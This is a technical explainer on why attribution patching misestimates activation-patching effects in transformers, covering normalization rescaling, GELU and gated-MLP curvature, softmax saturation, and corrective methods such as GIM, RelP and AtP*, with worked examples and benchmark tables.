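A shift of a few percent can matter because it multiplies the whole logit. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the patch removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5, and a and b are −0.02 and 0.1. The ratio S/S′ is then 1.015. Rescaling adds 0.15 to the logit and removing the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, so the true effect is about −0.36. An estimate that held the scale constant would give −0.5. Attribution patching gives −0.3 because its gradient includes the first-order change in the scale. Its error is about 16% of the true effect, and most of it comes from the dilution term, b²/2 times the logit of 10.

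Even a small patch can have a noticeable relative error if the base value is much larger than the effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers and several models, rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They limited each percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and say the figure is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size.

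### When further terms make the estimate worse

Could one reduce the error by adding more terms of the Taylor series? For a normalization layer, this depends on how long the patch is. At a fraction t of the way along the patch, the squared length of the stream, divided by its base value, is

q(t) = (1 + at)² + (bt)² = 1 + 2at + (a² + b²)t².

The exact output divides by the square root of q. A Taylor series around t = 0 converges only up to the nearest point where the function breaks down, and that point may be a complex number. Here the function breaks down where q is zero. If b isn't zero, the two solutions are

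t = (−a ± ib)/(a² + b²).

Both lie at the same distance from 0, which is 1/√(a² + b²), or ‖x‖/‖δ‖. This distance is the radius of convergence. The complete patch is at t = 1, so the series converges if the activation difference is shorter than the stream and diverges if it is longer. (Including ε increases the radius very slightly, by replacing ‖x‖ with √(‖x‖² + dε).)

The third row of the table, with a = 0 and b = 3, is well outside the radius. The exact output along v is 0.95. The first-order estimate is 3, adding the next nonzero term changes it to −10.5, and adding the one after that changes it to about 80.6. For b = 0.1, adding just the next nonzero term to the first-order estimate gives 0.0995, which agrees with the exact value to four decimal places.

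The Taylor series can diverge even when the normalization is smooth. Zhang and Wang note that both kinds of normalization are smooth wherever the scale stays away from zero, which is enough to make their cubic bound finite. In the b = 3 example, the scale only increases along the patch and never comes near zero. The series still diverges because its convergence depends on the function's behavior at complex values of t, even though patching uses only real values.

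Zhang and Wang report that activation differences exceed the radius of convergence on one task, the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M. Their evidence is that a single second-order correction made the estimates worse. The final normalization layer is unlikely to be the cause, since a head's activation difference would have to be longer than the whole final residual stream. Earlier normalization layers, where the stream is shorter, and the softmax in later attention layers are more plausible causes. The softmax has its own singularities at complex values, which can make the radius for the whole network smaller than ‖x‖/‖δ‖.

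## Does removing or freezing normalization reduce the error?

If normalization layers cause the poor estimates for the residual stream, removing them from the model should improve those estimates. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports no improvement from doing this in GPT-2 Small. Another approach, which takes less compute, leaves the model unchanged and treats each normalization scale as a constant when computing the gradient. Papers report large gains from methods that include this step, which seems to contradict the first result.

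### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Deleting all the normalization layers at once ruins the model, so the researchers removed them one at a time while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. To remove a layer, they replaced its standard deviation σ with a fixed number, the average of σ over all the tokens in a batch at the moment of removal, which makes the layer linear. They removed the layers before the MLPs first, then those before attention, and then the final one. They also added a loss term to keep σ similar across token positions, because large differences made training unstable.

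GPT-2 Small needed only 300 fine-tuning steps to work without LayerNorm. Its loss on held-out OpenWebText was then 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.10 for the original model and 3.01 for a control model fine-tuned for equally long with LayerNorm intact. So the model can do without normalization, though its loss is slightly higher than the control's.

They then compared attribution patching with exact patching on 480 indirect-object prompts, copying clean residual-stream values into the corrupted run before each block. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions in the control model and subtracted the same sum for the model without LayerNorm, so a positive score would mean that removing LayerNorm had reduced the error. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the errors were slightly larger without LayerNorm, if they changed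 at all.

Treating the 12 layers as independent measurements gives a 95% interval of about −0.08 to +0.03, so a small improvement is possible. The layers aren't really independent, though, because patches at different depths pass through many of the same later layers. There could also be an improvement in the last few layers that the average doesn't show, since the final normalization layer accounts for more of the remaining nonlinearity there.

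### Why direct logit attribution became exact

The same models gave a very different result for direct logit attribution, another common estimate. A head can affect the logits through later layers that read its output, and also directly, because its output stays in the residual stream and reaches the unembedding. Direct logit attribution estimates this direct effect.

To get a head's exact direct effect, one subtracts its output from the final residual stream, normalizes what is left, and compares the logits before and after. Direct logit attribution skips this renormalization. It divides the head's output by the original scale and then applies the unembedding.

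For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, the researchers compared direct logit attribution with the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 text sequences. The average error of direct logit attribution was 49% of the average direct effect in the original model (95% interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the control model and 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

The zero follows from algebra because, once the final normalization layer is linear, every step from the final residual stream to the logits is linear, so subtracting the head's output before or after that layer gives the same answer. A patch to an earlier residual stream also passes through the attention softmaxes and MLP activation functions in every later block, which remain when LayerNorm is removed. The paper therefore concludes that these nonlinearities probably account for most of the error in attribution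 patching.

### What the experiment leaves open

The patching test covered one small model, one task and one type of activation. It didn't include attention heads, whose errors are much smaller, so normalization could account for a larger share of them.

A more serious problem is that fine-tuning may have changed the other nonlinearities. In GPT-2 Medium, which the researchers examined more closely, removal had several side effects:

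- The residual stream at the first token, which reaches a length of about 3,600 in the models with LayerNorm, stayed between about 300 and 500.
- The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%.
- Three neurons in the last MLP layer that normally regulate the model's confidence stopped having any effect, and the model became overconfident.

The attention and MLP layers had to adapt to inputs that were no longer rescaled. If this made them more curved along the patches, the extra error could have cancelled an improvement from removing normalization. The control model doesn't rule this out, because its layers never had to adapt to such inputs. One could avoid the problem by keeping the original weights and holding every normalization scale at its base value during the patch.

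### Freezing the scale instead

Frozen normalization needs no retraining. The forward pass computes the normalization scale as usual, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. The Jacobian of the scaling step is then just √d/‖x‖ times the identity matrix, whereas the true Jacobian also removes the part of the activation difference δ that lies along the stream x. The two estimates of the normalized output differ by

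(√d/‖x‖) · x(x·δ)/‖x‖² = a·N(x).

As in the previous section, *a* is the length of the part of δ along x, as a fraction of the stream's own length. If δ is perpendicular to x, *a* is zero and freezing changes nothing. Otherwise, it adds a multiple of the normalized stream. At the final normalization layer, where the metric is linear in the normalized stream apart from a constant, this gives

frozen estimate = plain estimate + a·M,

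where M is the base value of the metric.

Comparing the normalized outputs shows when this extra term helps. In units of √d, the exact output is (1 + a)/R along x and b/R perpendicular to it, where R is the new length of the stream divided by the old one. Freezing gives 1 + a and b, so the frozen output has exactly the right direction but the wrong length. The size of its error is |R − 1|, the relative change in the length of the stream. The table gives the size of the error in the normalized output for several patches.

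| Patch | a | b | Plain error | Frozen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sideways change | 0 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Stream 50% longer, same direction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rotation by 60°, same length | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Longer and rotated | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.24 |
| Removal of a head aligned with the stream | −0.02 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Deletion of the whole stream | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

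(In the last row, R is zero and the formula doesn't apply, but both the frozen and the exact outputs are zero.)

Freezing the normalization scale is exact when the patch rotates the residual stream by an angle θ without changing its length. Replacing the whole stream with the one from a matched prompt is close to this case if the two streams have similar lengths. For a pure rotation, freezing removes the error M(1 − cos θ) that the plain estimate makes at the final normalization layer.

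But freezing increases the error when the patch mainly changes the length of the stream. For a small patch, freezing gives the smaller error in the normalized output only if *a* is between −b² and 0, meaning the patch shortens the stream along the stream's own direction by about as much as the sideways part lengthens it. The head removal in the fifth row, which is the example from the previous section, falls outside this range. Holding the scale constant there also gave a worse logit estimate than the plain gradient.

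Direct logit attribution freezes the final normalization layer in this way, so its 49% error in GPT-2 Small shows how large the error from freezing can be when one removes single heads. The error would probably be smaller for a difference between two logits, which usually has a smaller base value.

Freezing normalization can also make the error shrink more slowly as the patch gets smaller. The error of an ordinary first-order Taylor estimate shrinks with the square of the patch's size, but with normalization frozen, it shrinks only in proportion to the patch's size if part of the patch points along the residual stream vector.

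### When several components change together

One reason to freeze the scale for small patches is to measure each component's contribution before the rescaling. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain gradients make components look less important than they are, partly because of the self-repair through normalization that Rushing and Nanda found. The paper's method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), freezes the scale for this reason.

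Ignoring the rescaling is a mistake for a single patch, because the rescaling is part of the true effect, but ignoring it can be right for several components together. If we estimate the effect of deleting each piece of the final stream separately, the plain estimates add up to zero, as the previous section showed. The frozen estimates add up to −M, the true effect of deleting all the pieces together.

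GIM makes two other changes to the gradient, also to estimate joint effects. One is to recompute the attention softmax at a higher temperature in the backward pass. When a head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information, suppressing either token's attention score changes nothing, because the softmax moves its weight to the other token, but suppressing both removes the information. The plain gradient for each score is close to zero, which is correct for either change alone. The higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly, so the gradient no longer vanishes.

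The other change halves the gradient at each multiplication of two quantities that depend on the same input, such as queries and keys. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a model multiplies an input X = 3 by 4 to get the query and by 5 to get the key, so the product of query and key is 180. Setting X to zero changes the product by −180, but the gradient predicts −360, so halving gives the exact answer. This only works for deletion. If X falls from 3 to 2.9, the product changes by −11.8. The plain estimate of −12 is nearly perfect, and halving makes it −6. Edin and colleagues raise a different problem. They call the correction an oversimplification because a component's output may affect the queries much more than the keys.

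### Why GIM does well on circuits and badly on single heads

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well a circuit (a selected part of the network) reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. Each method scores the connections between components, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones and replaces all the others together. GIM averaged 2.13 on the benchmark, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching of connections. On a second benchmark score, which ignores the signs of the estimates when choosing connections, GIM did only about as well as a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients.

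The benchmark also includes exact patching of single connections, with results for three combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Exact patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.20 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.26 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.47 |

A perfect estimate of the single-patch effects would get the same score as exact patching. GIM scores much higher than that on both Qwen tasks, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't mean a method has a small Taylor error. It makes sense that estimates of joint effects do well on it, since the benchmark replaces many connections at once.

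Zhang and Wang tested how closely GIM matches exact patches of single heads. Its top-5 error was significantly higher than that of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. GIM raised the error from 18.1% to 54.7% on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, and from 60.8% to 89.5% on factual completion in Gemma-2-9B. The one exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, where the error fell from 44.1% to 41.4%.

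By contrast, the median error for Pythia-410M's heads on 20 prompts fell from 4.4% with attribution patching to 2.6% with GIM, and for pre-activation neurons it fell from 35.2% to 31.4%. GIM can improve the estimates for the many unimportant heads, which determine the median, and still worsen those for the few important ones. On factual completion in the same model, the top-5 error rose from 68.7% with attribution patching to 75.1% with GIM.

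GIM also found fewer of the most important heads. In Llama-3.1-8B on factual completion, its estimated top five included 24% of the true top five, against 46% for attribution patching. Oddly, Zhang and Wang's rank correlations show no such decline. In Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, Kendall's τ is 0.719 for both methods, although the top-five overlap is 47% for attribution patching and 29% for GIM. The correlations use scores averaged over prompts, which may explain part of this mismatch, but it is still surprising that two such different methods have the same τ.

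These tests may provide little evidence about frozen normalization, because Zhang and Wang describe their version of GIM only as a change to the softmax gradient and mention neither freezing nor halving. The results are better evidence against using the softmax correction for single patches than against freezing the normalization scale.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed relevance patching (RelP) for single patches. It multiplies the activation difference by a modified gradient and takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. The modifications come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that works backward from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Its rules are meant to keep the total constant from layer to layer. The plain gradient does not keep the total constant at a normalization layer, but freezing the scale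 corrects this.

RelP uses these rules:

- **Normalization layers:** freeze the scale.
- **Activation functions:** GELU multiplies a neuron's pre-activation z by a factor that depends on z. RelP treats the factor as a constant, so it uses the average slope between 0 and z instead of the slope at z.
- **Linear layers:** use the ordinary gradient.
- **Gates:** halve the gradient where an MLP layer multiplies two signals that depend on the same input. This applies only to the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models.

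Another rule treats the attention weights as constants, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use it. The table gives the full results of their comparison on the indirect-object task, where the metric was the difference between two logits. Each figure is a correlation with exact patching.

| Model | MLP output: plain | MLP output: RelP | Attention output: plain | Attention output: RelP | Residual stream: plain | Residual stream: RelP |
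|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
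| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and its correlation is slightly lower in the other, GPT-2 Small's attention outputs. The gains are largest for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. RelP is still unreliable in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where its correlation for the residual stream is only 0.549.

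These figures don't measure how accurate the individual estimates are. A method that doubled every true effect would have a perfect correlation and an error of 100%. Zhang and Wang measured errors but left RelP out of their comparison because it works with larger units, such as whole layer outputs.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, which takes more computation. As with GIM, this tests the effect of changing everything outside the circuit together.

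### Do the two results conflict?

Both experiments covered GPT-2 Small's residual stream on the indirect-object task. Removing normalization didn't reduce the error, but RelP, which freezes normalization, raised the correlation from 0.753 to 0.968.

The simplest explanation is that the gain comes mostly from RelP's activation rule. GPT-2 has no gates, RelP leaves the attention gradient unchanged, and its rule for linear layers is the ordinary gradient. Only freezing the normalization scale and replacing the slope of the activation function can therefore explain the improvement in GPT-2. If normalization contributes little to the error, as the removal experiment suggests, then the activation rule must account for most of the improvement, either alone or in combination with freezing.

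Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the rules separately, so this remains an inference. Freezing could still account for part of the gain, because it is nearly exact at a normalization layer when the two streams have similar lengths. The studies also differ in ways that could matter. One measured absolute errors and the other measured correlations. The removal experiment used the corrupted run as the base, while RelP took its gradients on the original prompt. Removal also changed the model's weights, which RelP left intact.

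Edin and colleagues tested the effect of freezing by itself, though on a different problem, scoring the words of a prompt by their importance to the answer. They removed freezing from GIM and kept the other two changes, using five models and six datasets. They measured how much the model's confidence drops when the highest-scoring words are removed. Without freezing, this measure got worse in 22 of 30 cases and better in six, five of them in Qwen2.5-3B. They also measured how well the model does with only the highest-scoring words, and this got worse without freezing in 29 of 30 cases.

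Freezing therefore clearly matters for this purpose. But both measures remove many words at once, which is the case where freezing has an algebraic advantage, so normalization may still contribute little to the error of a single patch. Running RelP on GPT-2 Small with only one of its two rules at a time would show how much of the gain comes from normalization and how much from the MLP activation functions.

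## How do GELU and gated MLPs add error?

If normalization contributes little to the error, the functions inside the MLP layers are an obvious suspect. Each MLP neuron applies a fixed function f to its pre-activation z. In GPT-2 and Pythia, f is the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined as

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For large positive z, this probability is close to 1, so the neuron passes z on almost unchanged. For strongly negative z, both the probability and the output are close to 0. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) still describes GELU as widely adopted. Its main relative is the SiLU, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which uses a logistic curve instead of Φ.

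### Where the functions bend

*Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the first two derivatives of GELU:

- GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z),
- GELU″(z) = (2 − z²)φ(z).

Here φ is the standard normal density (the bell curve), which falls off quickly away from zero. The second derivative is positive between −√2 and √2 (about ±1.41) and slightly negative outside that range.

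| z | GELU output | GELU slope | GELU second derivative | SiLU slope | SiLU second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.088 | −0.032 |
| −2 | −0.046 | −0.085 | −0.108 | −0.091 | 0.050 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | 0.242 | 0.072 | 0.302 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.242 | 0.928 | 0.302 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.085 | −0.108 | 1.091 | 0.050 |
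| 3 | 2.996 | 1.012 | −0.031 | 1.088 | −0.032 |

Beyond about three units from zero, GELU is practically two straight lines, flat on the left and with slope 1 on the right. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) notes that GELU is close to z times a logistic curve in 1.702z, so SiLU is roughly GELU stretched by a factor of 1.7. SiLU's curvature is therefore lower than GELU's at zero but stays positive out to ±2.40.

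The error from GELU depends less on the size of a patch than on where it starts and ends. Moving z from 2 to 3 changes GELU's output by 1.04, close to the 1.09 estimated from the slope at 2. An equally large patch from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the output by 0.50, but the estimate from the slope at −0.5 is only 0.13.

### A neuron that switches on

Suppose a patch moves a neuron's pre-activation from z = −3 to z = 2. GELU's output rises from −0.004 to 1.954, so the true change is 1.96. The slope at −3 is −0.012 and the activation difference δ is 5, so the first-order estimate is −0.06, which has the wrong sign and misses nearly all of the effect.

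This is the flat-region problem that Kramár and colleagues describe. The second derivative at −3 doesn't help either, since it is slightly negative. SiLU and ReLU have the same problem. With SiLU, the true change is 1.90 and the estimate is −0.44. With ReLU, which outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the true change is 2 and the estimate is 0.

RelP, the modified gradient from the previous section, doesn't fix this case. It uses the average slope between 0 and the base value, which is Φ(−3), or about 0.001, so it predicts a change of 0.007. The average slope between the base and source values, 0.39, would give the right answer.

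The cubic bound on the remainder is too loose to be useful for such a large patch. Zhang and Wang calculate that the third derivative never exceeds 0.779 in absolute value for GELU, or 0.308 for SiLU. With δ = 5, the GELU bound is about 16, although the neuron's output changes by only about 2.

A patch further upstream has the same problem at many neurons. Replacing one head's output in GPT-2 Small can shift all 3,072 pre-activations at that position in each later MLP layer, and attribution patching uses the base slope for each. Most of these shifts are probably small enough for the base slope to give a good approximation, but the estimate misses the contribution of any neuron that the patch switches on.

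### Gated MLPs multiply two changing numbers

Many newer models use gated MLP layers. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) replaced the MLP's first linear map and activation function with two linear maps of the same input, applied an activation function f to one of them, and multiplied the results entry by entry. Each hidden unit therefore computes two numbers, g and u, and outputs f(g)·u. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the map that produces g the gate projection, the map that produces u the up projection, and the map that returns the result to the residual stream the down projection.

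In SwiGLU, f is SiLU, and in GeGLU it is GELU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Of the models Zhang and Wang tested, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 use SwiGLU, and the two Gemma models use GeGLU.

Suppose an upstream patch changes g by Δg and u by Δu, and write Δf for the resulting change in f(g). The unit's output changes by exactly

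u·Δf + f(g)·Δu + Δf·Δu,

but the first-order estimate is

u·f′(g)·Δg + f(g)·Δu.

The estimate has two errors. It replaces Δf with a linear approximation, as for an ordinary neuron, and drops the cross term Δf·Δu, the effect of both factors changing together. If both factors increase by 10%, the product grows by 21% and the estimate is 20%, but if both double, the product grows by 300% and the estimate is 200%.

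The two errors can compound. Let g go from −3 to 2 as before, with GELU as f, while u goes from 1 to 3. The output changes by 5.87, of which 3.92 is the cross term, but the first-order estimate is −0.07. The gate is nearly closed in the base run, so changes in u have little effect there, and the gradient at that point doesn't account for the same patch opening the gate.

The cross term appears even when f is linear. Shazeer's paper also describes a bilinear layer, which has no activation function, and there the cross term is the layer's entire error. The term disappears only if the patch leaves one of the two factors unchanged. Patching u alone causes no error within the unit, because the output is linear in u when g is fixed.

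Measured errors aren't clearly larger in gated models, although one might expect them to be. On the indirect-object task, the top-5 errors that Zhang and Wang measured for attention heads were about as large in the three gated models as in GPT-2, and smaller than in Pythia-410M. These models also differ in size, training and normalization, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gate. Zhang and Wang suggest that GeGLU may help explain why curvature changes more evenly across layers in Gemma than in GPT-2, but they didn't test this.

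### Separating the neuron from the rest of the network

For an ordinary neuron, we can work out how much of the error comes from its own function. Let h = f(z) be its post-activation value, and let G be the metric as a function of h, so that M = G(f(z)). The chain rule gives M′ = G′·f′, and differentiating again gives

M″ = G″·(f′)² + G′·f″.

The first term is the curvature of everything after the neuron, which I'll call downstream curvature.

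 The second is the neuron's own curvature, multiplied by G′, the rate at which the metric responds to the neuron's output.

Which term is larger depends partly on the neuron's starting value z. At z = 0, GELU's slope is 0.5 and its second derivative is 0.798, so the two terms are equal in size only if G″ is about 3.2 times G′. At z = 2, GELU is nearly linear, so the terms are equal in size when G″ is only 0.09 times G′.

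This split covers only the second-order term, but there is also an exact version for patches of any size. Patching z or h has the same true effect, G(f(z + δ)) − G(f(z)). The post-activation estimate is G′·[f(z + δ) − f(z)], and the pre-activation estimate is G′·f′(z)·δ. Subtracting one from the other gives

pre-activation error = post-activation error + G′·[f(z + δ) − f(z) − f′(z)δ].

The bracketed term is the error from linearizing the neuron's own function, and it equals 2.02 in the example. The post-activation error comes entirely from the rest of the network.

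Zhang and Wang's measurements show that the neuron's own function is a larger source of error than the downstream part in at least some cases. If the downstream part were always at least as large, the pre-activation error would be at most twice the post-activation error, and its median would be at most 8.6% in Pythia-410M and 12.4% in Pythia-2.8B. The measured medians are 35.2% and 35.4%, far enough above these limits to suggest that the neuron's own part is larger in most cases.

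This comparison assumes that the two samples contain similar neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, both samples have 27,393 measurements, but Pythia-410M has 5,871 before the function and 2,943 after it. Also, medians describe typical neurons, so the few neurons with the largest effects could be different.

### The case for downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that most of the error comes from the network's response to the patch, not from local curvature at the patched component, and that earlier corrections failed because they used only the local kind. They give three results for this:

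- The curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) across three model families.
- The correlation between the two was only 0.04.
- Correcting the estimate with f″(z) alone gave an error of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

The correction they tested, ½f″(z)δ², gives a change in the neuron's output rather than in the metric because it omits the factor G′. By the chain rule, the neuron's own contribution to the second-order error is ½G′f″(z)δ².

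Leaving G′ out of the correction can produce a very large error even when the neuron's own function is the only source of curvature. Suppose the rest of the network is linear, with G(h) = 0.01h, and a patch moves z from 0 to 0.5. The true effect is 0.00346, and the first-order estimate is 0.0025, which is 28% too small. Adding the correction with G′ gives 0.00350, an error of about 1%. Adding it without G′ gives 0.102, about 30 times the true effect.

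The low correlation has a similar explanation. Two neurons with the same f″ can have very different values of G′ and therefore affect the metric's curvature differently. If G′ varies widely enough between neurons, f″ alone will predict very little, even in a network with no downstream curvature.

The 2-to-66-fold gap is better evidence for Zhang and Wang's view. If the rest of the network were linear, the ratio would equal the size of G′, so increasing a neuron's output by one unit would have to change the log-probability by 2 to 66. That seems too much for most neurons, which suggests that downstream curvature contributes.

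However, the gap is hard to reconcile with the 750% error. If f″ is too small by at least a factor of two, a correction based on it should also be too small, but a 750% error means the correction was far too large. Both results could be correct if they describe different neurons. The ratio can easily be large where f″ is close to zero, whereas the correction adds the most error where f″ is large and G′ is small.

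Zhang and Wang also argue that f″ should add little curvature to the metric, because most of the path from a neuron to the output is linear and linear steps don't compound curvature. The linear part consists of additions to the residual stream, normalization layers that are nearly linear for small patches, and the unembedding. As they say, f″ by itself is a poor guide to the metric's curvature. But linear steps multiply the first-order estimate and the neuron's own curvature by the same G′, so the relative error stays the same. If the whole path were linear, G″ would be zero and the neuron's own function would cause all of the error.

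Their conclusion holds for attention heads, which make up most of their experiments. A head's output passes through a linear map into the residual stream, so all of the error in its estimate arises later in the network. Some of that error may still come from GELU, because patching a head changes the inputs to the GELUs in downstream MLPs. For pre-activation neurons, their test shows that f″ alone can't correct the estimate, but it doesn't show that the neuron's own function is a minor source of error. A fairer test would use G′f″, which needs no extra backward pass because G′ is the gradient at the post-activation value.

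### Passing the change through one function exactly

If a neuron's own function causes much of the error, the easiest fix is to use the post-activation estimate. This takes no extra computation because both runs have already computed the neuron's output. In the example, it gives 1.96·G′ instead of −0.06·G′, and the estimate is exact if the rest of the network is linear. Kramár and colleagues used post-activation values for this reason. In a gated MLP, the equivalent estimate uses the change in the whole product f(g)·u, which includes the cross term.

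This works directly only when we patch the neuron itself. For a patch to an earlier component, Kramár and colleagues propose a version that estimates the effect along a single connection. It linearly approximates the change in the neuron's pre-activation, applies the activation function exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient. The extra step takes almost no compute if every neuron is a separate unit, but considerably more if the unit is a whole MLP layer and the prompt is short. They calculated the compute required but did not test the method's accuracy.

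They did test the same idea on attention. A head scores the query at one position against the keys at that position and earlier ones, and the softmax turns these scores into attention weights. The softmax has the same flat-region problem when a weight is close to 0 or 1. For example, if a key has a weight of 0.01 and a patch raises its score by 6, the weight increases by 0.79, to 0.80, but the first-order estimate of the increase is only 0.06.

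Their 2024 method, AtP*, includes a fix for queries and keys that recomputes the softmax and linearizes only what comes after it. For a query, it combines the source query with the base keys to get the patched weights p′ₖ, and then estimates the effect as

Σₖ (p′ₖ − pₖ)·∂M/∂pₖ,

where pₖ is the base weight on key k and the derivative comes from the usual backward pass.

Keys are harder because one key can affect the attention weights of every later query. Recomputing all of them separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But patching one key changes only one score per query. If the score changes by Δs, the key's weight changes from p to p′, where

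p′/(1 − p′) = e^Δs · p/(1 − p),

and all the other weights shrink or grow by the same factor, (1 − p′)/(1 − p). This shortcut reduces the cost to the square of the prompt's length. Fixing every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes.

On the city–country prompt in Pythia-12B, the fix raised the ranks of many underrated queries and keys and accounted for most of AtP*'s improvement. Many of the components that attribution patching had missed were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot, as expected if the softmax was the cause. The comparison covers only rankings, not the size of the errors.

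The fix applies only to the first softmax after the patch. Patching a query can still change the inputs to later attention layers, and the method still linearizes the softmaxes in those layers. The fix also doesn't help when a head's output is patched, because that output comes after the head's softmax.

This makes Zhang and Wang's comparison with AtP* hard to interpret. They report that AtP* reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.9% for head outputs in Pythia-410M, and from 35.2% to 33.8% for pre-activation neurons. But they wrote their own implementation and describe its query-key step as linearizing the softmax, whereas the original recomputes it. The 750% result is also not evidence against AtP*, because the original method multiplies an exact change by the downstream gradient and never uses f″.

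### When small errors nearly cancel an estimate

A neuron can also affect the metric along several paths, and a small error on one path can cause a large relative error in the total if the effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron's direct effect on the output is 1.00 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If GELU or softmax nonlinearities make attribution patching overestimate the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small.

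The other part of AtP*, GradDrop, addresses this problem. It runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If blocking a layer removes one of two opposing effects, the estimate for that pass is no longer close to zero. This makes an important component less likely to end up at the bottom of the ranking, though it doesn't make any single path more accurate.

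In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had underestimated most severely. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, so later layers must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Because cancellation depends on the prompts, GradDrop is less useful when results are averaged over many prompt pairs. In that case, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching on post-activation values for neurons.

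## Should the gradient be taken at the clean or the corrupted run?

Attribution patching estimated a change of −0.06 for the GELU neuron that moves from z = −3 to z = 2, because it used the slope at −3. Using the slope at 2, which is 1.085, would give 5.43. The true change is 1.96, so the first estimate is wrongly close to zero and the second is almost three times the true value.

In general, the gradient should come from the base run, the one being patched, because each run belongs to a different patching experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain it. The gradient should therefore come from the corrupted run in the first experiment and from the clean run in the second.

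The main papers follow this rule. Nanda and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* take the gradient at the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues take it at the clean run, as do Zhang and Wang, judging by their notation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which score the connections between components, also use the clean run.

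### Why the other run's gradient changes the question

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" if both words are present. Suppose the metric is A × B, where A is 1 if the head's output carries "Nobel" and B is 1 if the current word is "Peace". A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

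Corrupting A in the clean run lowers the metric by 1, but restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect. The same is true of any component that needs two clean inputs, though the size of the drop may differ. The gradient with respect to A equals B, which is 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. Because the metric is linear in A, each gradient gives the exact effect of patching A in its own run, but the wrong effect for the other run. A zero gradient on the corrupted run is therefore not always a Taylor error, since it can correctly show that restoring A alone has no effect.

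In the GELU example, the two gradients differ only because of curvature, since nothing changed except the neuron's own value. In a real model, the source run differs from the base run in every activation that the change of prompt affects, so its gradient reflects both curvature and interactions like the one between A and B.

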